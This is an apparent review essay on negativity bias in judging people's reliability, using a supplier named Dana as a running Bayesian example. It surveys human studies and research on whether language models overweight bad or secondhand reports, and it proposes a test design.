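Later research on lying suggests that a few people lie far more than the rest. In 2010, Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster published a survey of 1,000 American adults, who reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% said none, and about 5% had told half of all the lies. The average person in that 5% told roughly 18 times as many lies as the average person outside it. A one-day survey can't distinguish a habitual liar from a usually honest person who lied a lot that day, so Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for 91 days. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes accounted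 for the rest.

"Liar" is therefore a meaningful description of a small minority, to which a new supplier probably doesn't belong. False emails are similarly concentrated in the supplier example, where the unreliable tenth of suppliers send 30 of the 48. But the diary study also found that lies made up only about 7% of what people communicated, and that almost 90% of them were white lies. Someone who constantly tells white lies may still be accurate about shipments.

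### Why one lie tells more than one truth

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of behavior distinguishes one kind of person from another. Liars often tell the truth, because they often have no reason not to, whereas honest people rarely lie. A lie is therefore stronger evidence that someone is a liar than a true statement is that they are honest.

In the supplier example, a false statement is 15 times as likely from an unreliable supplier as from a reliable one (30% compared with 2%). A true statement is only 1.4 times as likely from a reliable supplier as from an unreliable one (98% compared with 70%), so it takes about eight true statements to cancel one false one. APS's *Why It's So Hard to Shake a Bad First Impression* reports that the psychologists Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien argue that people have a much lower threshold for forming a negative impression than a positive one, and should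 perhaps give others more chances to redeem themselves. The advice may be good, but these figures also support having a lower threshold for negative impressions.

The underlying idea, which Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer set out in 1979, is that people expect a very honest person to stay within a narrow range of behavior and a very dishonest person to vary more (described in Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*). Reeder later tested this by asking participants what people would do for a reward. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found a similar pattern in 1987. In a 1989 review, they used diagnosticity, or how well a behavior indicates someone's character, to explain why bad behavior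 weighs more in moral judgments.

The same theory predicts that good news should count for more when the subject is ability. A skilled machinist can make a bad part on a careless day, but an unskilled one can hardly make a very difficult part at all, so one excellent part reveals more than one bad part. People do seem to judge ability this way. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*, attribute both patterns to people giving more weight to behavior they think is rare. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer, in *Keeping up impressions*, found that a good first impression of someone's extraversion or openness was fairly resistant to contrary evidence. These results are hard to explain if people just overreact to anything bad.

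The argument that bad acts reveal more about character than good ones gives less support to harsh judgments of minor faults. Rusconi and colleagues asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly and how likely a dishonest person was to behave honestly, along with similar questions about 14 other moral traits. Earlier researchers had mostly studied extreme cases, but these questions left out words such as "very". On average, the students thought the good person was about six percentage points more likely than the bad person to act out of character. A second study, in which 52 students estimated how many of ten actions would be out of character, gave the same result.

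If those students were right, an honest act would be stronger evidence of character than a dishonest one. Suppose honest suppliers give false dispatch dates 30% of the time and dishonest ones do so 75% of the time. A false date is then 2.5 times as likely to come from a dishonest supplier as from an honest one, while a true date is 2.8 times as likely to come from an honest supplier as from a dishonest one. But the students were describing their expectations, and a real supplier that gave false dates three times in four would probably go out of business. Rusconi and colleagues suspect that people hold these expectations to protect themselves, since it is safer to expect lapses from good people than decency from bad ones.

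Still, the result is a useful warning against giving small faults too much weight. Many honest people write "it's going out today" about a parcel that leaves tomorrow. If 20% of reliable suppliers and 40% of unreliable ones do this, then doing it only doubles the odds that a supplier is unreliable. A forged tracking number is stronger evidence, because honest suppliers almost never forge one. An assistant should give a bad report extra weight only when the act it describes is rare among honest people.

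### A good report of equal strength

Diagnosticity concerns particular acts, whereas "Dana is a liar" and "Dana is honest" are summaries, and either could be strong or weak evidence. Suppose the colleague praises Dana instead of complaining, and such praise is ten times as likely if Dana is reliable. The chance that Dana is unreliable falls from 10% to about 1%, and belief in the Tuesday email rises from about 95% to 98%. The equally strong complaint lowered that belief by 12 percentage points, almost five times as much as the praise raises it.

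This happens because the assistant already expected Dana to be reliable. Praise could raise its belief in the email only a little, because that belief could not exceed 98%, the rate for reliable suppliers. As the assistant's starting opinion of Dana gets worse, the asymmetry disappears and then reverses.

| Chance beforehand that Dana is unreliable | Belief in the email, no report | After the complaint | After equally strong praise |
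|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% | 85% |

A bad report's larger effect on opinion is therefore not enough to prove bias. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) describes an experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some read about a street vendor who changed his frying oil every day, and others read about a restaurant manager who had used the same oil for a long time. Compared with people who read neither story, the bad story lowered agreement that most people can be trusted by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good one raised it by 0.23. Liang treats this as clear evidence of negativity bias. But the two stories may not be equally informative, and the bad one had only about twice the effect, a smaller imbalance than correct arithmetic produces for Dana. Revising an opinion of people in general because of one cook may be the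 more obvious mistake.

The opposite inference, that people who barely change their impression of someone must be biased, is just as risky. Kim, Park and Young (2020) call for re-examining studies in which people kept their impression of someone despite new information, because keeping it can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

A better test of bias is to supply both reports. If one colleague complains about Dana and an independent colleague gives equally strong praise, the ratios multiply to one, and belief in the email should return to 95% whichever report comes first. A listener who ends up lower has given the complaint too much weight. This test works only when the reports are equally strong, and ordinary praise rarely has a ratio of ten. If a polite colleague speaks well of 60% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones, the praise has a ratio of only two and raises belief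 in the email to about 97%. It deserves less weight because this colleague praises freely. Praise from someone who complains about nearly everybody would deserve much more.

### How good news gets lost in the retelling

Even a fair listener can go wrong by treating the stories they hear as a representative sample of what the person did. *When the dirt sticks*, by Ames and Kammrath, reports four studies, mostly with business students, on what happens to an impression as people pass it on.

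In one study, students read about a fictional coworker named Tim, who had done three admirable things at work. He had also thrown a folder across the room and kicked a chair after a junior analyst answered a client's question in his place. Each student described Tim in an email to a classmate, who then described him in an email to a third person. The first emails mentioned the outburst 91% of the time and any given good act 51% of the time. In the second emails, the figures were 72% and 9%. Although Tim had done three good things and one bad one, the average second email mentioned about 0.7 bad acts and 0.3 good ones.

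General compliments survived better than examples. The second emails still contained more favorable remarks about Tim than unfavorable ones, about 3.3 to 2.2. So they described his good side in general terms but still told a story about his bad side. A listener will probably find the story more vivid and can also check it more easily.

Explanations were often left out too. In another version, two of the good acts came with a less flattering reason, such as Tim joining a recruiting trip to avoid a training session. Only 23% of these reasons reached the first email, and 9% reached the second. Thomas Gilovich had argued in 1987 that excuses for bad behavior also disappear. He expected the loss of explanations to make good people sound better and bad people sound worse, but Ames and Kammrath found that good impressions usually got worse as well.

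They saw this in descriptions of real acquaintances, which students passed along a chain of four people. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average rating of liked people fell from 3.7 to 2.7, and that of disliked people fell from −0.1 to −1.5. The first drop could be sensible caution, because a vague fourthhand compliment should leave a listener closer to neutral. But caution can't explain the second drop, which moved away from neutral. The last listeners were less confident than the original tellers, but their confidence was unrelated to how far their impression had drifted.

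Bad items might get passed on more often because they are unusual rather than because they are bad. To check this, Ames and Kammrath gave 120 students profiles that contained equal numbers of good and bad items overall, though some profiles were mostly good and others mostly bad. At the end of the chain, listeners recognized 50 of the 300 bad items and 28 of the 300 good ones. But the pattern may depend on the relationship between teller and listener. These students were casual acquaintances, and when Gilovich studied pairs of friends, the listeners came to think even better of people the teller liked. Ames and Kammrath suggest that acquaintances tell bad stories to entertain each other, while friends want to share each other's loyalties.

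In Dana's case, the most important detail missing from a retelling is how many emails were accurate. Suppose the assistant hears only that Dana once gave a wrong dispatch date. If it treats this as a random sample of Dana's statements, the likelihood ratio is 15, and the chance that Dana is unreliable rises from 10% to 62%. If the user then explains that Dana's other nine emails were correct, the chance falls to about 7%, below the original 10%.

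When nobody knows the full record, the assistant can still allow for people mentioning mistakes and forgetting the rest. Among suppliers who have sent ten emails, 97% of the unreliable ones and 18% of the reliable ones will have made at least one mistake, so a mistake by Dana is about five times as likely if she is unreliable. After 50 emails, nearly two-thirds of reliable suppliers will have made one too, and it is less than twice as likely. A single bad story from a long-standing customer is therefore surprisingly weak evidence. One of the most useful questions an assistant can ask the user is how many dealings the story was picked from.

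### Ignoring the word "allegedly"

Listeners also seem to ignore words meant to weaken an accusation. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people photographs of strangers while a recording described something each stranger had done. Some descriptions were neutral and some were shocking, such as a woman drowning her baby. Half of the shocking ones were stated as fact, and half included a phrase such as "allegedly" or "people say".

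The participants later saw the faces again and judged each person as negative or neutral. They chose "negative" for 95% of the people in the factual stories and 93% of those in the hedged ones, compared with 7% in the neutral ones. The average likability ratings on a five-point scale were 1.82, 1.84 and 3.38, respectively. Recordings of the participants' brain activity also showed no difference between the factual and hedged stories.

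A two-button choice is a crude measure, because someone who thinks an accusation is probably true will press the same button as someone who is certain. The likability scale avoids this problem, but the hedges may have been too mild to make much difference. A separate group rated the factual statements 6.65 out of 11 for trustworthiness and the hedged ones 5.70. Even so, if dislike had fallen in proportion to trust, the people in the hedged stories would have scored about 2.1 for likability, but they scored 1.84.

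The second experiment, with 24 people, included good deeds such as resuscitating a tourist. Here the participants themselves rated the hedged statements as less trustworthy, but the hedges again made no reliable difference to their judgments. Participants judged the stranger positively 83% of the time after a factual good deed and 78% of the time after a hedged one. This result counts against Baum and colleagues' idea that people might ignore the hedge only when a stranger sounds dangerous. The error seems to apply to gossip in general. If bad stories are the ones that get passed on, as Ames and Kammrath found, the error still does more harm to people with bad reputations.

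Secondhand information can also keep influencing people after they have better evidence. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) had participants play repeated games in which they trusted a partner with money and the partner either honored or betrayed that trust. Participants also read a short description of something trustworthy or untrustworthy the partner had done. The partner's conduct in the games affected their opinions, but after dozens of rounds the description still influenced how much money they would risk, what they thought of the partner, and how they remembered the partner's behavior.

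The description is still evidence, so some lasting influence is reasonable, but it should become very small. If the user checks ten of Dana's emails after the colleague's complaint and finds them all true, the chance that Dana is unreliable drops from 53% to about 4%. Confidence that the next email is true should then be about 97%, compared with 98% if the colleague had never complained.

Letting the order of the reports matter is hard to defend on any account of the evidence. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, reanalyzed three published studies and ran two new experiments. They found that negative items affected people's responses to later positive ones more than the reverse, even in tasks that asked people to judge the second item by itself. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order, so an assistant that thinks worse of Dana when the complaint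 comes before the praise is making a mistake. In the earlier studies, the first item had less influence when people rated it before seeing the second, which suggests a possible remedy.

The other habit is treating a moral fault as evidence about unrelated abilities. In four experiments with 1,418 participants, *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) found that people drew stronger conclusions about ability from immoral behavior than about morality from incompetent behavior. A report that Dana lied about a price is a reason to check Dana's next quotation, but hardly a reason to think that Dana packs boxes badly.

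### Bad impressions that nobody corrects

A reasonable first impression can still lead to a biased opinion, because it affects what people see next. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Jerker Denrell points out that people usually keep dealing with those they like and avoid those they don't. They are therefore likely to see evidence against a mistaken good impression, but may never see any against a mistaken bad one. This can make bad impressions last longer even if people weigh everything they see correctly.

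The supplier example shows how large the effect could be. The colleague wrongly criticizes 45 reliable suppliers and fails to criticize 50 unreliable ones, so the two kinds of mistake start out almost equal in number. Suppose buyers drop everyone the colleague criticized. Of the 50 unreliable suppliers they keep, more than 40 will send at least two false emails in their next ten, so buyers will soon have good reason to doubt them. But the 45 reliable suppliers who lost their orders cannot show that the colleague was wrong. After a few months, most of the colleague's uncorrected mistakes will be about reliable suppliers.

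These uncorrected opinions also become secondhand claims. A buyer who left Dana three years ago can still sincerely call Dana unreliable, and the lack of later trouble isn't evidence either way because the buyer placed no later orders. An assistant should ask when the source last dealt with Dana. Denrell also argues that bad impressions are more likely to change when people have to keep meeting each other. A small trial order would have a similar effect, which is a reason besides kindness to prefer it to dropping Dana.

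When people do keep watching, bad impressions may be easier to revise than good ones. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, asked participants to predict the choices of two people who could earn money by giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The worse person would deliver a shock for about £0.43, while the better one wanted £2.40. The researchers matched the sequences of choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn about both people equally well, but participants were less certain about the worse person and revised their opinion of that person more readily. Participants judging basketball players revised their views of weak and strong players at similar rates. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* also found that men in prison were less certain about the worse person.

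The last of Siegel and colleagues' main studies had 364 participants and changed the person's behavior partway through. Participants revised their opinion more when someone who had behaved badly improved than when someone who had behaved well improved. Overall, though, ratings still moved more when behavior got worse (about 22 points) than when it got better (11), although the change in behavior was the same size. Siegel and colleagues think that signs of a threat make people pay closer attention, which would explain both the strong reaction to bad news and the willingness to reconsider.

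The results fit Denrell's argument, because Siegel's participants had to keep watching the person they disliked, while a buyer who has changed suppliers doesn't have to keep watching the old one. The participants also saw the wrongs for themselves, and the wrongs were mild. Siegel and colleagues doubt that the findings extend to crimes such as assault. Someone who has only heard that Dana is a liar may be slower to reconsider, since they have none of Dana's choices to watch.

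### What a fair updater should keep

An assistant should give a bad report more weight than a good one only when the evidence justifies it. A proven lie about something honest suppliers rarely lie about should count for more than a proven truth, and it may take eight or more accurate emails to offset it. If the assistant initially expected Dana to be honest, a complaint should also lower its belief in Dana's email more than equally strong praise would raise it. The assistant should give little weight to praise from a source that praises nearly everyone.

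The assistant should remove any extra weight a bad report gets only because bad news spreads and is remembered more easily. It should ask what good or ordinary dealings the story left out, treat "allegedly" as meaning the claim is unproven, and reach the same conclusion whether it heard the praise or the complaint first. It should also rely on checked emails instead of the colleague's opinion, and not count years without contact as confirmation. If it can't find out what a retelling omitted, it should use a smaller ratio, as it did for the customer with 50 emails and one bad story.

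People also react strongly to bad news because overlooking a threat can do more harm than overlooking a kindness. Evolutionary explanations of negativity bias, which Liang reviews, rest largely on this point. Evidentialists would say that this difference in harm matters to whether to check the shipment, not to whether Dana is lying. An assistant counts the same danger twice if it raises its estimate to be safe and then also acts cautiously because the stakes are high.

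## Whether language models weigh bad information more heavily than good

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up people's habit of giving bad news too much weight. Testing this would require giving a model equally strong good and bad reports about the same person and comparing how much each changes the model's reading of what that person writes. Nobody appears to have done this. Several studies come close, but they measure different things, and their results are mixed.

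### Verdicts after a run of rejections

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models judged 63 items (pieces of code, forum comments and meals) by answering questions such as "Is this code production-ready?" Each model judged each item in a fresh conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions about other items. Temkit supplied the answers to those earlier questions, making them 90% "no", 90% "yes" or an even split.

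Mostly negative histories changed a model's answers to the same item by an average of 17 percentage points, and mostly positive ones by 11. The ratio, 1.52, is Temkit's main evidence that negative history has more influence. History had more than twice the effect on items where the model's answers were most divided in fresh conversations than it had on items the model always answered the same way. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50, so the models were not treating each answer as further evidence.

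Temkit concludes that negative and even balanced histories push models toward "no". But the ratio of 1.52 measures only the size of the changes, and other numbers in the paper suggest that they went the other way. By the paper's formula, a positive score after a mostly negative history means more "no" answers, and the average score after those histories was −0.113. If the formula is right, the models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often after a run of rejections. A follow-up experiment on code fits this reading. Without any history, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a probability of only 13% and 14%, and both negative and positive histories raised it.

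Even if Temkit's interpretation is correct, the experiment is very different from Dana's case. A model should mostly ignore verdicts on ten other pieces of code when judging the eleventh, because they reveal little about it, whereas a colleague's complaint about Dana is evidence about Dana and should have some effect. The history also looked like the model's own earlier answers, so Temkit may have partly measured a model's tendency to agree or disagree with itself.

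A general bias toward the word "no" could also explain some of the difference, since a negative history would reinforce it and a positive one would have to overcome it. Temkit checked this by asking two models "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. For GPT-4.1 Nano, histories full of "no" still had the larger effect, but the ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12, and for Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 1.11 to 0.98. With only 21 items, neither change was statistically reliable.

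Flipping the question is not enough to identify a model's bias, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows with 1.35 million trials on ten models. Huang separated the effects of the answer word, its position and the verdict it expresses. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and more weakly favored whichever answer came last, but it had no measurable preference for rejecting things. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased when Huang flipped the question, yet it preferred the affirmative verdict however that verdict was labeled. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also ties the lean toward "no" more to the question's format than to its content. A model that answers "no" when asked whether Dana is trustworthy may therefore be reacting to the form of the question as well as to the colleague's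 complaint.

### Matched news about patients

The best-matched comparison of good and bad evidence concerns hospital patients. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive care records to ask a model, Qwen3-8B, how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the model's previous assessment fixed and made only the breathing measurements better or worse, by matched amounts. Strong bad news raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points, while equally strong good news lowered it by 26. For subtle changes, the figures were 16 and 12.

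A patient's risk that starts at 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so Zeng and Zhang also divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. By this measure, bad news still had more effect when the evidence was moderate or strong, but good news had slightly more effect when the evidence was subtle.

Dividing a change by the room available for it also makes equally strong evidence look unequal. In the supplier example, a complaint with a likelihood ratio of ten raises the chance that Dana is unreliable from 10% to 53%, which is 47% of the possible increase. Equally strong praise lowers the chance to about 1%, which is 89% of the possible decrease. The praise therefore looks much stronger by this measure, whereas the complaint looks much stronger in percentage points.

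This correction therefore makes an even-handed reasoner seem to favor good news whenever the starting risk is below 50%. Zeng and Zhang found the reverse for strong evidence, even among the patients with the lowest starting risk. If those patients started below 50%, the model must have treated the bad news as stronger evidence than the good. That might have been correct, because a sharp fall in a patient's oxygen level may reveal more about the need for a ventilator than an equal rise does. Changes of equal size are not always equally informative, and the same may be true of opposite claims such as "Dana is a liar" and "Dana is honest".

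Bad news can also influence a model more just because it contradicts the model's initial answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's after advice that opposed its answer, but only 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. If an assistant starts from the assumption that most suppliers are honest, a complaint about Dana contradicts that assumption and praise supports it. The assistant could overreact to the complaint for that reason alone, in which case it would also overreact to praise of a supplier with a terrible reputation.

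### People described by two acts

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Dana's case because its models judged people. It introduces a test called Moral Composition Arena, in which ten models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better. The models first compared people described by one act each, then people described by two, such as someone who pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car but also lied to a friend to avoid missing a television show.

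The choices produced ratings under the Elo system, which comes from chess. Everyone starts with 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, taking more for beating a higher-rated opponent. The gap between two opponents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Zhang and colleagues compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues, such as giving away a spare sandwich and reminding a server about an unpaid bill. When the models rated the acts separately, the two groups' totals were almost identical (2,119 and 2,120 points). When the models judged whole people, the group with the extreme virtue scored 35 points higher. All ten models favored that group, but the preference was small, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time.

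If models gave bad acts extra weight when combining acts, the minor wrong should have pulled the first group down. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that models give extra weight to extreme acts. On the negative side, people with two minor wrongs did better than people with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue. Extra weight on extreme acts would explain this, but so would extra weight on the worst thing a person has done, which older experiments found in human judges. The separate ratings of the acts were also less closely matched in this comparison, so part of the gap may reflect how bad the extreme wrongs were.

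Zhang and colleagues showed 25 participants five of the comparisons in which one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues. All ten models favored the same person each time, but the participants agreed with the models in 62% of their choices, which was not reliably different from an even split. An assistant with the models' preference might give a colleague's one dramatic story about Dana more weight than a careful person would, whether it was about a forged invoice or a heroic weekend delivery.

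The study can't rule out a negativity bias at an earlier stage. Any extra weight the models give a bad act when rating it alone is already part of that rating, so matching the totals hides it. The study also presented every act as an established fact, whereas an assistant has to allow for the colleague being wrong.

### Charitable readings of a motive

Models tend to attribute good motives to people when the facts are settled but the motive is not. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario in which a physician, Dr. Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. Dr. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated Dr. Bauer's motives on a six-point scale. On average, the models rated hostile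 motives, such as wanting to humiliate the colleague, 1.07 points lower than people did, and the wish to help others 1.13 points higher.

People who saw more hostility in Dr. Bauer thought less of him, but this connection was significantly weaker in four of the five models. A model that gave bad information too much weight would show a stronger connection. However, the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which can weaken such a connection.

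In one version of the scenario, the reader heard about the events secondhand, some time afterwards, instead of learning of them as a recent event in their own team. People who read this version rated Dr. Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than people who read the firsthand version, but the two groups' hostility ratings did not differ reliably. The models' duty ratings hardly changed (−0.06 to +0.07 points). The two groups of people also differed in age and in how researchers had recruited them, so the secondhand wording may not have caused the lower duty ratings.

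*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found the same charitable pattern in Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models. Wu and Shi also gave Gemma a similar story about an employee named Stephan and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". Gemma named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, while people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs, depending on the version of the story. Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge. It was 7% or less when they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair.

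Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma detects malice but has learned not to report it. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular motive from a model's internal activity. The internal signs of hostility were about as weak as the ratings, which is evidence against this explanation. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signs. Gemma therefore seems to overstate good motives in its answers but detect little malice, though the probes might miss some of what it represents about motives.

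A model can start with a charitable view of someone and still react strongly to bad information. If it rates malice as unlikely, that rating has a lot of room to rise when the model is given a reason for malice, and the grudge sentence did change Gemma's answers dramatically. This does not show a bias toward bad information, because Wu and Shi did not match the grudge sentence with an equally strong sentence about a good motive. A sentence reminding Dr. Bauer of his professional duty barely raised the duty rating, probably because it was already near the top of the scale.

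Dr. Bauer is also in the colleague's position, not Dana's, because he is reporting someone else. An assistant that readily assumes accusers act out of duty may be slow to consider that the colleague resents Dana. It could then be unfair to Dana by giving the complaint too much weight. The scenario doesn't test this directly, since readers knew that the fraud was real.

### Trust in people and in statements

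In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) described people as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. Based on these descriptions, five models from OpenAI and Google, along with human participants, rated a manager, set the size of a loan or a donation, chose how long to travel with a guide, and decided how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. In the manager scenario, the difference between high and low integrity changed the models' ratings by an average of 3.22 points, but people's by only 1.28.

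A description of someone's character can affect models much more than it affects people. But comparing a good description with a bad one can't show which had the larger effect. That also requires a neutral description. Suppose a manager described as having high integrity scores 3.2 points above one described as having low integrity. If a manager whose integrity nobody mentioned would score just below the first, the bad description had most of the effect. If that manager would score just above the second, the good description did.

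The models' ratings of competence, kindness and honesty were also less closely related than people's ratings were. People who thought someone was competent tended to think that person was kind and honest too. If Dana lies about a price, an assistant like this may be less likely than a person to conclude that Dana also packs boxes badly.

Other researchers have asked models to judge statements without any reports about the people who made them. They usually measure truth bias, the share of statements that a judge accepts as true, whether or not they are. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, collected 4,800 judgments from eight models on hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models trained to reason step by step accepted 59% of the reviews on average, and other models 71%. Individual models varied much more, from about 45% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 91%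 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Truth bias also depends on the subject. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using more than 19,000 simulated participants according to Michigan State University (2025). The abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports a truth bias of 71.7% when people described their feelings about friends, but a bias toward seeing lies when interviewers questioned people about cheating. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that the truth bias of GPT-4o and Llama 3 also varied substantially with the kind of statement. A model might therefore rate a supplier's email about a shipment as honest and the same supplier's answer to an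 accusation as dishonest, even if nobody had complained about that supplier.

If a model already trusts most statements, praise can raise its trust only slightly, so a larger change after a complaint would not be enough to prove a negativity bias.

### The missing experiment

These studies provide good evidence that models react strongly to descriptions of character and give extra weight to extreme acts, but they do not establish that a bad report about a person changes a model's judgment more than an equally strong good one. None of them combines matched good and bad reports about one person with a later, neutral statement from that person.

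Dana's case could supply all of this. Researchers would give a model the rates from the earlier supplier example and add that the colleague praises 50% of reliable suppliers and 5% of unreliable ones, which makes praise as strong a piece of evidence as a complaint. The model would read a complaint, praise, one of each from independent colleagues with those rates, or a note that no colleague has dealt with Dana. It would then read the email about the Tuesday shipment and estimate the probability that Dana is unreliable and the probability that the email is true.

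The researchers should score the answers in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a likelihood ratio of ten moves a belief by 2.3 from any starting point. If the model updates correctly, equally strong good and bad reports will therefore change its opinion of Dana by equal and opposite amounts.

| Report | Chance that Dana is unreliable | Change in log odds | Chance that the email is true | Change in log odds |
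|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Complaint | 53% | +2.3 | 83% | −1.4 |
| Praise | 1% | −2.3 | 98% | +0.8 |
| Both | 10% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The changes in the model's belief in the email are unequal even in log odds, because the reports affect that belief only through Dana's general reliability. If half of all suppliers were unreliable, the imbalance would reverse, and the log odds would fall by 0.7 after the complaint and rise by 1.4 after the praise. Researchers who looked only at the email could find a negativity bias in one version of the experiment and a positivity bias in the other, even if the model reasoned perfectly. They should look for unequal weighting in the model's opinion of Dana, then check separately whether its belief in the email follows from that opinion.

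Suppose a model's estimate that Dana is unreliable rose from 10% to 70% after the complaint and fell to 2% after the praise. In log odds, the changes are 3.0 and 1.7, so the complaint had about 1.8 times as much effect as the praise. The changes in percentage points, 60 and 8, make the bias look much larger. Rounding matters at the low end, because an answer of 1% instead of 2% would have made the praise look much stronger. The version in which half of suppliers are unreliable avoids this problem, since the correct answers there are 91% and 9%. It also makes praise and complaints equally surprising, which would help to separate a bias toward bad news from a bias toward news that contradicts expectations. In a third version, in which most suppliers are unreliable, the praise would be the report that contradicts expectations.

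Stating all the rates tests whether a model can use evidence evenly when it is told how strong the evidence is. Real colleagues just say "Dana is a liar" or "Dana is honest". To make the test more natural, researchers could omit the rates and ask the same model, in separate conversations, how often a colleague would say each sentence about a reliable supplier and about an unreliable one. If the model estimates that people rarely call a reliable supplier a liar but praise almost everybody, the complaint should change its judgment more than the praise does, so an unequal response can be rational. It would count as bias only if it exceeded what the model's own estimates justify. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) already measures how a reported claim changes the probability of a different hypothesis, so the general method is not new.

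The earlier studies suggest several precautions. Each trial should use a fresh conversation, because a model's previous estimate can strongly affect its next one. Zeng and Zhang gave a model identical evidence about a patient and raised its new estimate by 26 percentage points by changing the earlier estimate they supplied from 10% to 90%. Some trials should include an irrelevant report, such as one about Dana moving to a new office, to show how much adding any report changes the estimate. Half the trials should ask for the chance that the email is false instead of true. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned toward optimistic forecasts while two of Anthropic's leaned toward pessimistic ones, so researchers should compare each model's answers with those it gives without a report.

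The experiment would also need many people, trades and statements. In Temkit's data, the results varied more with the choice of items than with the choice of model. Lerman and Dover found that some models' decisions depended on a person's age, sex or religion, so the experiment should repeat the same reports while varying Dana's age, sex and religion.

Finally, the reports should include both mild and extreme examples. The bad ones could range from a date that was a day out to a forged tracking number, and the good ones from a prompt reply to a weekend spent driving parts to a stranded customer. If models gave too much weight to both extreme stories and the right weight to both mild ones, the problem would be how they treat dramatic stories in general, and Zhang and colleagues have already found hints of this. An assistant could then correct for it by asking about Dana's ordinary deliveries,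 whether the story was flattering or not. If models gave too much weight only to the bad stories, the same question would be most useful after a complaint.

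## Whether language models discount a claim for being secondhand

A model that weighs good and bad reports evenly could still be unfair to Dana if it treated "a colleague says Dana lies" as though it had caught Dana lying. Tests suggest that most models discount secondhand claims, but usually only a little. The size of the discount can depend on things that have little to do with whether the source is right, such as how many times the text repeats the claim.

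### "Someone said that"

The most direct test is in *Hearsay or Fact?*, by An-Sheng Jhang. Models read a short description of an everyday scene and estimated how likely a further statement was. They then estimated again after reading one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

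Jhang ran the test on 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. With the "learned" wording, the extra sentence moved the models' estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The "someone said" wording reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no reliable difference.

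Jhang doesn't say how big the reduction should have been, because the scenes come with no correct probabilities. But a rough calculation can turn each reduction into a level of trust. If a false report would leave the estimate unchanged, the shift should shrink in proportion to the chance that the report is false. A model that shifts its estimate 86% as far for "someone said" is acting as if the unnamed speaker had an 86% chance of being right.

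| Model | Average shift after "you learned" | Average shift after "someone said" | Implied chance that the speaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 20.0 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 12.3 | 63% |

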